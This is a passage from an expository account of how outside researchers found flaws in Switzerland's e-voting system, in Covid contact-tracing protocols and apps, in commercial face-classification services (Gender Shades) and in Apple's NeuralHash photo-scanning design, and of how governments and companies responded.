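The same mistake undermined the codes on the paper sheets. Malware on a voter's computer could submit a nonsense vote and still get the right code back, so the voter would believe the vote had counted.

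Lewis's *Evoting security research* lists these disclosures along with fake proofs that anyone could download. The fake shuffle and decryption proofs passed when others ran them through the published code, so both flaws count as full breaks.

### Why the audits missed the flaws

Rolf Haenni of Bern University of Applied Sciences and Thomas Haines of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology had each found the shuffle flaw independently of Lewis's group. Haines then joined Lewis, Pereira and Teague in writing the full analysis. Three separate discoveries within weeks suggest the flaw was not especially hard for specialists to find once they could read the code.

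Official auditors had examined the system and missed the flaw. Scytl later said that its software already contained a safe method of generating the constants, but the program did not use it. Haines and colleagues found the code so convoluted that, as far as they knew, no auditor had noticed. The specification also described the unsafe method, so comparing the code with it would not have exposed the problem.

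Scytl had also produced a formal security proof. The proof assumed that the shuffle was sound, and it covered a correct decryption method rather than the one in the software. It may have been free of errors and still not have shown that the system voters would use was secure. Researchers found a similar gap between proof and practice with TLS 1.3.

Most of the 3,000 people in the intrusion test were trying to break into a running system, which is a poor way to find a faulty proof. In its announcement, *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019), the Federal Chancellery credited the publication of the code and stressed that the flaw did not let anybody into the system. This was true but missed the point, because the proofs existed to protect voters from dishonest insiders who already had access.

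Swiss Post said on the day of the disclosure that the problem had been solved. A spokesperson later said the whole purpose of the test was to find flaws, and Scytl said the exercise had "set a precedent" for government voting programmes. Lewis found Swiss Post civil but thought both it and Scytl played down the problem, and she called the test a publicity stunt. Swiss Post paid for the findings even though her group had not signed its agreement. Open Privacy's *Research into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System* lists Open Privacy's share as 2,500 francs.

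### New South Wales and Switzerland

The researchers published during a state election in New South Wales. The state's internet voting system, iVote, used Scytl code that outsiders had not been free to examine and discuss. Scytl confirmed the flaws, and the state installed an emergency patch while voting continued. The electoral commission said the decryption flaw did not affect iVote. In November 2019, after the commission had opened the code to wider review, Teague showed that it did.

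The state kept iVote for another two years. During local elections in December 2021, it failed under load and left some people unable to vote. Neither of the Swiss flaws caused the failure. A court later annulled three of the results, and the state then stopped using iVote.

On 12 March the Chancellery said that the shuffle flaw did not affect version 1.0, the version in use, which lacked the new checks. Researchers then reported more weaknesses, one of which was also in version 1.0. On 29 March Swiss Post announced that cantons could not use its system in the 19 May vote, saying that feedback on the published code had revealed critical errors. The Chancellery began reviewing how it licensed and certified voting systems. Cantons did not use any version of the system in the federal elections that October either.

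The researchers almost certainly caused the suspension, given its timing and Swiss Post's stated reason. It is less clear whether they influenced a larger decision in June 2019, when the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, dropped its plan to make internet voting a regular option. Open Privacy says that the council cited the flaws. The summary in the Federal Chancellery's *Media releases* instead attributes the decision to a consultation in which most respondents liked internet voting but thought the plan premature.

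The two governments dealt with related software and the same critics. People were already voting in New South Wales, so withdrawing iVote would have disrupted the election. Switzerland's next vote was seven weeks away, and its licensing system required the cantons and their supplier to show that they met the federal requirements.

### Redesign and repeated review

Swiss Post bought the rights to Scytl's code in 2020 and took over its development. That year the federal government asked Swiss and foreign experts in computing, cryptography and political science how the rules should change. The revised ordinance took effect on 1 July 2022. It limited internet voting to trials with part of the electorate, set more precise security requirements and called for more openness. The federal government also began commissioning the main examinations itself, which it had largely left to the cantons and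 their supplier.

Swiss Post now keeps the specification and code on a public website, where people can read them without signing anything. So outsiders can check each new version, including the repairs, rather than wait for an occasional test.

The first federal examination began in July 2021. In April 2022 the experts reported that the system was much better but still needed work, some of it substantial. Outside researchers were also finding problems. Three French cryptographers, Véronique Cortier, Alexandre Debant and Pierrick Gaudry, discovered an attack on the secrecy of votes, and Swiss Post changed the protocol. In 2022 Reversemode, who later wrote *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), showed that a malicious USB stick could run an attacker's program on the system's computers. He says this attack no longer works. Swiss Post has rewarded some of his work through its bounty programme, where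 he ranks first, but he publishes his findings openly.

Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau resumed internet voting on 18 June 2023, more than four years after the suspension, and Graubünden joined them in March 2024. By then the new system had been criticized and repaired several times.

Swiss Post still holds an intrusion test every year. In 2025 it confirmed one harmless finding and paid 500 francs. The 2026 test brought 85 reports, and Swiss Post confirmed six of them and paid 38,000 francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). It rated one finding as high severity because an attacker could have disrupted the voting server, though not altered votes. Swiss Post had paid about 246,000 euros in all its earlier bounty rounds.

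Swiss Post announced that the digital ballot box had withstood the 2026 attacks even though twice as many people took part as a year earlier, judging by the number of internet addresses (5,479, up from 2,600). This is weak evidence of security, because the 2019 test also attracted thousands of people and confirmed only minor flaws, while a handful of cryptographers found the critical ones by reading the code. It would be more reassuring to know how many specialists had recently worked through the proofs and what they had concluded.

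### The votes Basel-Stadt could not count

On 5 March 2026, three days before a federal vote, Basel-Stadt warned that it might be unable to decrypt its electronic ballot box. The canton never managed to decrypt it, and 2,048 votes went uncounted. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reported that about 10,300 Swiss citizens living abroad could vote online in the canton. The uncounted votes were too few to change any federal result.

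Decryption needs two passwords, one held by the canton's administrators and the other by its electoral commission, so neither group can open the ballot box alone. *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026), a review by the Canton of Neuchâtel and four other cantons, describes the usual arrangement. A computer generates passwords of 50 random characters, deliberately too long to memorise. Staff save each password on three PIN-protected USB sticks. Ten wrong PIN entries permanently erase a stick. In Basel-Stadt all three sticks holding the administrators' password failed, although a government spokesman said staff had used the correct code.

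The canton commissioned an outside investigation, and prosecutors opened a criminal case. A Reversemode post concludes from the published specification that the sticks must have held passwords needed only for the final decryption, which explains why people could still vote normally. The post doubts that three sticks would fail together by chance and suggests that somebody erased them on purpose. This is speculation, because the specification shows what the sticks were for but not who handled them or how.

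The fault lay outside the software that researchers had spent years examining. Other cantons reviewed their procedures with Swiss Post, the Chancellery and the federal cybersecurity office. They replaced USB sticks, improved the backup instructions, and began keeping an extra copy of the administrators' password on an encrypted offline computer in a safe that two people must open together. The extra copy makes losing the password less likely, but it could also be stolen.

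The cantons concluded that their procedures worked if people followed them. They were partly judging their own work, and in June 2026 they were still waiting for the results of Basel-Stadt's outside investigation. The Chancellery had already decided in April that a repeat was very unlikely, and it let St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau go ahead with internet voting in June.

Basel-Stadt's trials remain suspended, but internet voting is spreading elsewhere. Five cantons offered it on 29 November 2026, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026). Neuchâtel offered it for the first time since 2019, and 9,755 people there voted online. Geneva plans to resume internet voting in June 2027 with Swiss Post's system (Netzwoche's *Genf steht vor E-Voting-Comeback* (2026)). The telecommunications company Swisscom will run part of the system from 2028 (Inside IT's *E-Voting*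 (2026)), so reviewers will have a second operator to consider.

### Critics who reject internet voting altogether

Lewis objected to how Switzerland had built its system, but she called internet voting "a marvellous idea" and wanted an open, publicly funded replacement. Other experts think no amount of review would be enough. In 2018 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended against returning marked ballots over the internet, because no known technology could guarantee that they stayed secret, secure and verifiable.

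The design that Haines and colleagues examined gives these critics some good arguments. It relied on the voter's device to keep the vote secret, so malware on a phone could read the vote before the phone encrypted it. It also relied on the printing office, which knew every voter's codes and could have helped malware display the right ones. Reviewers can point out these assumptions, but they can't check that every phone is free of malware or that everyone at the printing office is honest.

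The return codes protect only voters who compare them with the paper sheet. Few voters in Halderman's mock election reported the errors on their printed ballots. Swiss voters may do better because they have to confirm their vote after seeing the codes, but the check still depends on how careful they are. An electronic failure may also make a recount impossible, as in Basel-Stadt, which still had all 2,048 encrypted votes but could not read any of them.

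Supporters can reply that postal voting has problems too, and that ballots from abroad may arrive late. For a Swiss citizen overseas, an imperfect online vote may well be better than a postal ballot that arrives too late to be counted. The argument is weaker for people who live in Switzerland and can easily vote by post. In February 2027 Graubünden will extend internet voting to 48 of its 100 municipalities, giving about two thirds of its voters access.

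## Contact-tracing apps, rival protocols and the owners of the phone platforms

In the spring of 2020, governments wanted phone apps that could warn people who had spent time near someone with Covid-19. Human contact tracers could not keep up with the cases, and patients could not name the strangers who had sat beside them on a bus. Cryptographers published several rival designs within weeks and attacked each other's work in public.

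No law required them to publish, whereas Swiss law had required publication for internet voting. Apple and Google turned out to be the main decision-makers because their software ran on nearly all smartphones and controlled how apps could use Bluetooth.

### Centralised and decentralised designs

The main designs all used Bluetooth in much the same way. Each phone broadcast an identifier, a random-looking number that changed about every 15 minutes, and stored the identifiers it received from nearby phones. Signal strength roughly indicated distance. Every design needed a server to pass information between phones. The designs differed in who created the identifiers and who looked for matches after a diagnosis.

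| | Centralised (NTK, ROBERT) | Decentralised (DP-3T, Apple and Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the identifiers | The server | Each phone |
| What a diagnosed user uploads | The identifiers the phone heard | Keys to the identifiers the phone sent |
| Who looks for matches | The server | Each phone |
| What the server's operator can learn | Which account sent any identifier, and who was near each diagnosed user | The keys of diagnosed users, and the internet addresses they came from |

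NTK was a German design in which the server sent the warnings. In ROBERT, from the French research institute Inria and Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC, phones regularly queried the server to check whether their owners were at risk.

Suppose Ines and Jon both test positive, and both their phones had picked up Maya's identifiers. The operator of a centralised system can then learn that Maya met both of them, although she has no diagnosis. With enough uploads, the operator can draw a social graph, a map of who meets whom.

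ROBERT's designers proposed to prevent this by sending each upload through an anonymous channel, so that the server could not tell which contacts belonged to the same patient. In *Centralized or Decentralized?* (2020), the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay argued that if the channels worked, the server would learn only the pseudonyms of people at risk. The DP-3T team replied that the channels would not work well enough to hide the graph.

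The fear of misuse was realistic. Singapore, which pioneered the centralised approach, later gave its police access to the app's data, as Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues (2022) recall in *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*. They designed DP-3T, so they were not neutral, but the Singapore case is on the public record.

### How DP-3T works

Carmela Troncoso of the Swiss university EPFL led the DP-3T (Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing) project. Its more than 25 members included Cas Cremers and Kenneth Paterson, who had both studied TLS 1.3. The team published its first design on 3 April 2020 and asked the public to criticise it. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) sets out the version of 25 May, whose simplest protocol is called low-cost.

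1. The phone picks a random secret key. Each day it replaces the key with a hash of the previous one: SK(t+1) = H(SK(t)). Anyone who has Monday's key can compute Tuesday's, but nobody can work back from Tuesday's to Monday's.
2. From the day's key, the phone computes all its identifiers for that day. If each lasts 15 minutes, it needs 96. It broadcasts them in random order.
3. The phone stores every identifier it hears, with the signal strength and the date, and deletes the record after 14 days.
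4. If the user tests positive, the health authority authorises an upload. The phone sends the server the key for the first day on which the user was probably infectious. It then picks an unrelated new key, so that nobody can use the old one to follow the user from then on.
5. Every other phone downloads the uploaded key and its date. It hashes the key forward to get the keys for the following days, recomputes the identifiers and compares them with those it has stored. It ignores any that it heard after the key came out, because by then anyone could have computed and broadcast them.
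6. If the matches add up to a long enough exposure at close range, the phone warns its owner.

The server only passes on the keys of diagnosed users, so its operator does not learn who met them. The upload could still reveal a user's diagnosis to someone watching the network, such as the owner of a Wi-Fi hotspot. Phones therefore send dummy uploads too, so that a user can plausibly deny that any particular upload was real.

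### Linking a diagnosed user's broadcasts

The low-cost protocol needs only 36 bytes per patient, because all the identifiers from the infectious period can be derived from one key. But publishing that key also reveals that those identifiers came from the same phone.

Suppose a man has altered his app to record the exact time of every contact. At 10:11 on Monday he was on a bus with eight other people, and at 14:14 on Wednesday he was in a shop with twelve. Later he finds that one identifier from each occasion matches the same published key, so he knows that the same infected person was in both places. If he remembers only one person who was both on the bus and in the shop, he knows who has tested positive. Without the link, he would have had eight suspects for the first contact and twelve for the second. Someone who placed Bluetooth receivers around a town could use the same link to trace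 an infected person's movements over those days. Users who never upload a key are not exposed in this way.

On 7 April DP-3T added a second protocol, which it called unlinkable. Each identifier comes from its own random number, and the server publishes hashed identifiers in a Cuckoo filter. The filter is a compact table that lets a phone check for a particular identifier without being able to read out the whole list. Patients can also leave out periods they want to keep private, such as a Friday night.

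This protection takes 2,880 bytes per patient, 80 times as much data. On Germany's worst day up to then, with 6,294 new cases, every user in the country would have had to download 17.29 megabytes instead of 0.19. In May DP-3T added a compromise that uses a new random key every two to four hours. With four-hour keys, the German download would have been 2.88 megabytes.

*A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) describes the unlinkable protocol as a response to claims that attackers could link identifiers. In its change log, the DP-3T team attributed many revisions to public feedback and cited specific comments, including one about a bug in how the server filled the filter. This is good evidence that critics improved the published design. Vaudenay's first critique was dated 8 April, a day too late to have prompted the unlinkable protocol, unless he had contacted the team earlier.

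### The dispute with PEPP-PT

DP-3T began as one of several projects in the Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing consortium (PEPP-PT), announced on 1 April. PEPP-PT said it supported both centralised and decentralised designs. By mid-April, DP-3T's members had concluded that PEPP-PT's leaders favoured a central database, and they left. One of them, Michael Veale of University College London, called PEPP-PT "a Trojan horse" on Twitter. Fortune (2020) reported that he also criticised it for not opening its code to inspection.

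According to Vaudenay, pressure from DP-3T's campaign led the remaining teams to publish the specifications of ROBERT on 18 April and NTK a day later. He disliked the campaign, which he called aggressive, so his account is good evidence that it had this effect. Outsiders could now examine the centralised designs too.

On 19 April 2020, more than 300 scientists signed the *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing*. They warned that some apps might allow "unprecedented surveillance of society at large" and said governments should reject any system that would let someone reconstruct the social graph. They wanted apps to be voluntary, to collect only the data they needed, and to have protocols and code that anyone could analyse. Several signatories had exposed flaws in other public systems: Kristian Gjøsteen in Dual EC, Tadayoshi Kohno in Diebold's voting machines and Vanessa Teague in the Swiss voting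 system.

But the statement was not an independent assessment of DP-3T. It listed DP-3T and three similar projects as privacy-preserving, and all eight of its press contacts were DP-3T members. Vaudenay objected that published attacks already showed none of the four deserved that description. Inria called the whole debate "misleading", according to CoinDesk's *European Contact Tracing Consortium Faces Wave of Defections Over Centralization Concerns*. The French privacy regulator, CNIL, approved ROBERT the same month.

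### Germany's reversal

Germany still backed PEPP-PT's centralised approach on Friday 24 April. On Sunday two ministers announced that it would use a decentralised one.

Busvine and Rinke (2020), in *Germany flips on smartphone contact tracing, backs Apple and Google*, reported that Germany abandoned a centralised app after Apple refused to relax its Bluetooth rules. An ordinary iPhone app could exchange identifiers over Bluetooth only while the phone was unlocked and the app was open on the screen, which would have made a centralised app nearly useless. A senior government source said Apple's refusal left no alternative. But Apple and Google were building a way for decentralised apps to work in the background.

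The researchers' campaign had also weakened PEPP-PT. Partners were leaving and complaining about its methods and its slowness to let others examine its work. Opderbeck, in *Contact Tracing Apps and Privacy*, attributes the reversal to both privacy objections and the phone makers' restrictions. The timing fits either explanation. The source's account deserves more weight because it is specific and because a government would be embarrassed to admit that a foreign company decided its policy. The objections probably made it easier for ministers to give in.

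### The first Apple and Google specification and its revision

Apple and Google had announced their joint system on 10 April. In their first specification, the *Contact Tracing Cryptography Specification* (2020), each phone created one permanent secret, the tracing key. The phone derived a daily key from the tracing key and the date, and the day's identifiers from the daily key. A diagnosed user uploaded only the daily keys for the infectious days.

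Nobody could derive the tracing key from a daily key, or tell that two daily keys came from the same phone. Outsiders could therefore link a patient's broadcasts within one day but not across days. This was already better than DP-3T's low-cost protocol, in which one key let outsiders link a patient's broadcasts over the whole period.

The weakness was the permanent key. Anyone who extracted it from a phone, for instance with malware or after a police seizure, could compute every daily key the phone had ever used or would use, and then identify that phone's broadcasts in Bluetooth recordings of any age. DP-3T's chain of hashes did not have this problem, because earlier keys could not be computed from later ones and phones deleted keys after two weeks.

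The companies removed the permanent key within two weeks. Version 1.2 of Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) places the change in version 1.1, dated 23 April. The phone now picks a new random key each day and keeps 14 of them, so someone who steals the stored keys learns nothing about earlier or later days.

Version 1.1 also encrypted the extra data that a phone broadcasts with each identifier, including the power of its Bluetooth signal, which helps the receiving phone estimate the distance. Signal power differs between phone models, so anyone who could read this value could use it to help tell phones apart. After the change, other phones could decrypt the data only if the sender tested positive and released the key.

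The companies credited officials for the revision. MacRumors' *Apple and Google Strengthen Privacy of COVID-19 Exposure Notification System* attributed it to feedback from officials around the world, and The Register's *Apple and Google tweak key bits of contact-tracing privacy plan* reported that the companies had consulted government and health agencies. Neither article mentioned academics. The Register also described changing identifiers as new, although the first specification already included them.

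Researchers may still have had some influence. DP-3T says on its project page that it was working with both companies, and officials could have passed on objections they had read. But no public evidence connects a particular criticism to the random daily keys.

It is also hard to tell how much of the companies' basic design came from DP-3T. Troncoso and her co-authors say that DP-3T "heavily influenced" it, but they also mention very similar protocols that other teams published at the same time. The companies made their announcement only a week after DP-3T's first release, and the two designs derived their keys differently.

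DP-3T went on to ask Apple and Google to adopt its later privacy improvements and to let outsiders audit their code. It recommended a new key every two to four hours, but the companies kept the daily keys.

### Britain and France

The British government chose a centralised app and tested it on the Isle of Wight in May 2020. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published the design at the start of the trial. It said in *High level privacy and security design for NHS COVID-19 contact tracing app* (2020) that it intended to publish the code as well.

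Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague examined the app and reported seven problems, according to the BBC that month. An attacker who exploited the registration process could steal encryption keys, then block warnings or invent contacts. The app stored unencrypted data on the phone, which police could use to work out when two people had met. It also changed each user's identifier only once a day, so someone could track a phone from an office to a later meeting. Culnane considered the registration attack unlikely and the unencrypted data a greater risk.

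The NCSC said it already knew about most of the problems. Its technical director, Ian Levy, thanked the researchers and promised fixes, which he said might take several releases. Culnane and Teague also wanted a law to limit what officials could do with the data, and suggested a decentralised design. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, had already said existing data protection law was enough.

On 18 June the government abandoned the app and turned to Apple and Google's system, mainly blaming poor detection. In tests the British app had recognised about 75 per cent of nearby Android phones but only 4 per cent of iPhones, and Hancock said that Apple would not change its software. Culnane and Teague had obtained a promise of patches. They had also recommended the larger change, but the government gave a different reason for making it.

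France kept its plan for a central server even though Apple refused to relax its Bluetooth rules there too. In late April more than 400 French specialists in cryptography and security signed a letter warning about the dangers of tracing apps. The government launched StopCovid, which used ROBERT, on 2 June anyway, and argued that a public health system should not depend on American companies. After three weeks about 1.9 million people had downloaded the app, and it had warned 14 of them. The government relaunched it under a new name in October and kept the central server.

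The French case shows that expert opposition and Apple's refusal together were not enough to force a redesign. A redesign also required ministers to care more about having an app that worked on iPhones than about controlling the system themselves.

Researchers did get a narrower problem fixed in France. Alain Passelègue and a colleague organised seminars on tracing apps for French researchers, partly to compare what the designers had specified with what the government had deployed. In June Gaëtan Leurent, a cryptographer at Inria, found that StopCovid uploaded all the contacts a phone had recorded. The government had said the app would send only contacts of at least 15 minutes within one metre. By the time CNIL confirmed the problem in July, a new version filtered the list before uploading it. Leurent was not fully an outsider, since Inria led the project.

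### Attacks that decentralised designs did not stop

Five days after DP-3T's first release, *Analysis of DP3T* (Vaudenay, 2020) described several ways to abuse the system. Vaudenay worked at EPFL, the same university as Troncoso.

An attacker could cause false alarms by recording identifiers outside a hospital, where people were more likely to be infected, and rebroadcasting them near a rival athlete or job applicant. If one of the recorded people later tested positive, the victim's phone would report a contact that never happened. With DP-3T's low-cost protocol, recordings could be replayed for the rest of the day, because phones stored only the date of each contact. The unlinkable protocol cut this to one identifier's lifetime, about 15 minutes. Apple and Google allowed a margin of two hours.

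A time limit does not stop a relay attack, in which one accomplice near a hospital instantly forwards patients' identifiers to another near the victim. An attacker who relays a broadcast from Apple and Google's system can also alter the encrypted transmit power. The specification warns that this value is not authenticated, and flipping a bit of the encrypted value flips the same bit of the decrypted value. An attacker who lowers the stated transmit power can make the contact look closer than it was.

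Vaudenay proposed a two-way exchange in which the receiving phone would send a random number and the broadcasting phone would have to compute a reply from its secret key. This defeats replays because a recording would not contain the right reply to a new number. Relays would still work unless the phones also compared their locations, which creates another privacy risk. Troncoso and her co-authors say two-way connections would also have used much more battery power and caused interference in crowds.

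DP-3T's white paper accepted that relay attacks were unavoidable with one-way Bluetooth broadcasts. It also argued that an attacker could identify patients under any system that sends warnings, including a centralised one, by registering many accounts and using each for a single meeting. If the account used at Tuesday's lunch received a warning, the lunch companion had tested positive. It conceded that this is easier in a decentralised system, where one modified phone is enough, and relied partly on data protection law to deter people from trying.

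DP-3T also suggested a defence against long-distance eavesdropping. The phone would split each identifier into pieces and broadcast them separately, and a listener would need a minimum number of pieces to reconstruct it. The team estimated that a phone within five metres would reconstruct the identifier more than 99.9 per cent of the time over five minutes, while ordinary equipment 16 metres away would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Doing this efficiently would probably have required changes to phones' Bluetooth chips. Apple and Google's phones broadcast the whole identifier each time.

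In his second paper, Vaudenay concluded that centralised systems endanger all users if the authority is dishonest or somebody breaks into the server, whereas decentralised systems endanger diagnosed users, but almost anyone nearby can carry out the attack. He considered the choice between them subjective. That seems right about the protocols themselves, but a single breach of a central server could expose millions of people, whereas somebody with a modified phone can identify only patients who come within range.

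These weaknesses carried over to the finished apps. The NGI Review Facility, which assessed Italy's app, noted that attacks on DP-3T probably also applied to Apple and Google's system. Switzerland launched SwissCovid on the companies' system on 25 June. Two months later, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux (2020) reported in *Lessons from SwissCovid* that attackers could still inject false alerts and trace users. The most important of these attacks had been in print since April. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux also argued that reporting a diagnosis through the app in effect made it public.

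### The Android logs

In 2021, Joel Reardon of AppCensus, a firm that tests the privacy of mobile apps, found that Android phones copied the identifiers they sent and received into a system log. Nobody could have found this flaw by reading the specification. Ordinary apps could not read the log, but hundreds of apps that phone makers and network operators had preinstalled could. Someone with a copy of the log could compare it with the published keys and learn whether the phone's owner had tested positive or had been near someone who had.

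Reardon reported the flaw to Google in February 2021. Google did not consider it serious enough for a bounty. AppCensus published the finding in late April, after waiting 60 days. Google then said that it was already distributing a fix and had no sign that any app had used the data.

Reardon thought the fix was simple, since Google only had to stop writing the identifiers to the log. The deadline and the press coverage may have sped it up, but this is hard to judge because Google said the fix was already on its way. The outside code audit that DP-3T had requested in 2020 might have found the problem before millions of people installed the apps.

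### Dependence on two companies

By 2022 more than 40 apps in Europe and the Americas used Apple and Google's system, and they had been downloaded an estimated 90 million times or more. Troncoso and her co-authors, who helped deploy five national apps and the server that connects apps across Europe, thought some integration with the operating system was necessary. An app cannot reliably control the hardware address that a phone broadcasts over Bluetooth, so only the operating system can change that address together with the contact-tracing identifiers. If the address stays the same while the identifiers change, anyone can follow the phone, however good the cryptography is.

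But the companies went further than this required. They fixed in advance much of the calculation that turned contacts into a risk score. Health experts in Switzerland, Spain, Portugal and Estonia wanted to add up a person's exposure over a day, but early versions could not do this. Those countries' apps had to query the phone several times to work around the limit, which delayed warnings by up to eight hours until a later version solved the problem. Owners of some older iPhones had to wait six months before they could use an app at all.

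Hoepman (2022) objected in *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* that Google and Apple were dictating to health authorities how to trace contacts. He also worried that the function, once built into the operating system, could lie dormant and later be used for mass surveillance. A company that can add a tracking feature to every phone can add others, and Apple's 2021 plan to scan users' images for child abuse material raised a similar fear.

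The DP-3T team got much of what it had campaigned for because Apple and Google controlled the phone platforms, but it later criticised that control. Troncoso and colleagues credit the companies with quickly creating an international standard and building it efficiently, but complain that two companies decided which apps to permit and how those apps could work. They want governments to develop more of their own software and infrastructure, and they want phones whose manufacturers do not have sole control over installing and updating apps. With such phones, however, Apple might not have been able to stop Germany from launching a centralised app.

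## Machine-learning products changed after outside tests

Critics of contact-tracing apps could read the protocols they attacked, but companies that sell machine-learning products usually keep their models and the data used to train them secret. Outsiders can still use these products as customers do, and can measure how often a product fails by sending it many well-chosen inputs and checking the answers.

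### Gender Shades

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii sold online services that labeled faces in photos as male or female. Their documentation gave no accuracy figures on the standard tests for this task. Buolamwini and Gebru tested all three services in April and May 2017 for *Gender Shades* (2018).

Existing collections of test photographs contained few darker-skinned women, who made up 4.4 per cent of the people in one US government set. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. They measured how often each service got a person's sex wrong.

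Each service's error rate for lighter-skinned men was at most 0.8 per cent. For darker-skinned women, it was 20.8 per cent at Microsoft, 34.5 per cent at Megvii and 34.7 per cent at IBM. An overall score obscured most of this difference. IBM's service was right about 87.9 per cent of all the faces, but darker-skinned women, who made up a fifth of the sample, accounted for about 94 of its roughly 154 mistakes.

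Poor photographs are unlikely to explain most of the gap, although the portraits from African parliaments tended to have lower resolution. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were of good and consistent quality and included both lighter and darker faces. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's mistakes in this group were on darker-skinned women. The check is rough because only 91 of the South Africans had lighter skin. The researchers left open whether skin colour itself caused the errors. Darker-skinned women may also have differed from the people in the training data in face shape, hair or make-up.

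They sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, seven weeks before the *New York Times* reported the results. Gebru worked for Microsoft's research division, so the study was only partly external to Microsoft.

### Named and unnamed companies

All three companies released new versions after receiving the paper, IBM within 66 days, Microsoft within 189 and Megvii within 190. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits, which they had not shared with any company. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

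| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

The results do not prove that naming a company made it improve. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. Two companies are also a small comparison group, and the researchers did not choose at random which companies to name. The 2018 results do show that a low error rate was achievable by then, and that advances in the technology did not automatically bring companies to it.

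According to Quartz, IBM said when the study came out that it had already spent nine months working on a replacement. If so, it had started about half a year before it received the paper, and the study can at most have sped up the work. IBM also said that the new version was wrong about only 3.5 per cent of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Raji found a rate almost five times as high, because IBM had counted only the answers to which its software assigned at least 99 per cent confidence.

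Microsoft's improvement is easier to attribute to the study. In June 2018 the company presented its update as a response to recent concerns about skin tone, and linked to the Gender Shades project. It said it had expanded its training data, begun collecting more and improved the classifier, and had cut errors on darker-skinned people by a factor of up to 20. On the parliamentary portraits, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by a factor of about 14.

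These repairs covered one narrow task. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition programs, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches could be 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. The push for more varied data also caused a new problem when IBM built a collection of faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr without knowing they would be used this way.

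Some critics did not want facial recognition made more accurate, because the police could use it for surveillance. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police forces, at least for a time. Campaigners had been citing Gender Shades for two years, but the timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the gender classifier it had earlier worked to improve.

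### How Apple planned to scan photos

Apple's Bluetooth rules had helped settle the dispute over contact-tracing apps, but its own photo-checking design met much stronger resistance. On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that before uploading photos to iCloud, its online storage service, iPhones in the United States would check them for known images of child sexual abuse. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) notes that companies storing people's photos already scanned them. Apple's innovation was to do the matching on the customer's phone.

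Apple published a detailed description of the cryptography, and specialists began discussing it at once. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2021) called the cryptography interesting in its own right. Apple did not publish the program that determined whether two pictures matched.

That program, NeuralHash, had to give the same output for a picture and a resized or compressed copy of it, whereas an ordinary hash function's output changes completely if a single pixel changes. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) explains that a neural network describes the picture with a list of numbers, and the program reduces each number to a single bit.

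Suppose the list has only two numbers, x and y, and the three bits record whether x is positive, whether y is positive and whether x is larger than y. A photo described by (3, 1) gives 1, 1, 1. A compressed copy might be described by (2.8, 1.1), which gives the same bits. An unrelated picture described by (5, 2) gives them too. A function that tolerates small changes must produce some collisions like this. Anyone who can run the function can alter a picture little by little until its bits match those of another.

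Apple relied on a threshold to deal with accidental matches. The phone would attach an encrypted voucher to each photo, and Apple could open the vouchers of matching photos only when an account had enough of them. This used a technique called secret sharing. With a threshold of two, for example, a key of 5 could be hidden as the point where the line y = 5 + 3x crosses the vertical axis. Each matching photo reveals one point on the line, such as (1, 8) or (2, 11). Many lines pass through a single point, so one match reveals nothing about the key, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. A higher threshold works the same way, using a curve that takes more points to determine.

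MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30 matches, after which its staff would review them. Apple put the chance of a false alarm at one in a trillion, according to Asecuritysite's *Apple’s CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021).

That figure is believable for accidental matches. If an innocent photo had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, someone with a million photos would have one false match on average, and the probability of 30 or more would be about 1 in 10^33. This calculation assumes that the matches are independent accidents, so it does not apply when someone deliberately makes pictures that cause false matches.

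### The extracted function and Apple's reply

On 18 August 2021 a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar announced that NeuralHash was already in released versions of Apple's software and explained how to extract it. Within hours Cory Cornelius, a researcher at Intel, had produced a grey, noisy image with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. Others ran the function on their own pictures, and *Apple, CSAM Scanning, and You* describes one such test. Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow searched a standard research collection of about 1.4 million pictures and found two pairs of different images whose hashes matched naturally. The collection has about a trillion possible pairs, so his result gave some support to Apple's claim that accidental matches were rare.

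Apple replied that the extracted version of NeuralHash was generic and not final. It also said that once an account passed the threshold, its servers would check the matches with a second, secret hash function before anyone reviewed them. Apple had described this second check five days before the extraction and had included it specifically to catch manipulated pictures. To get an innocent person reported, an attacker would have had to plant about 30 pictures that fooled both hash functions and then the human reviewers.

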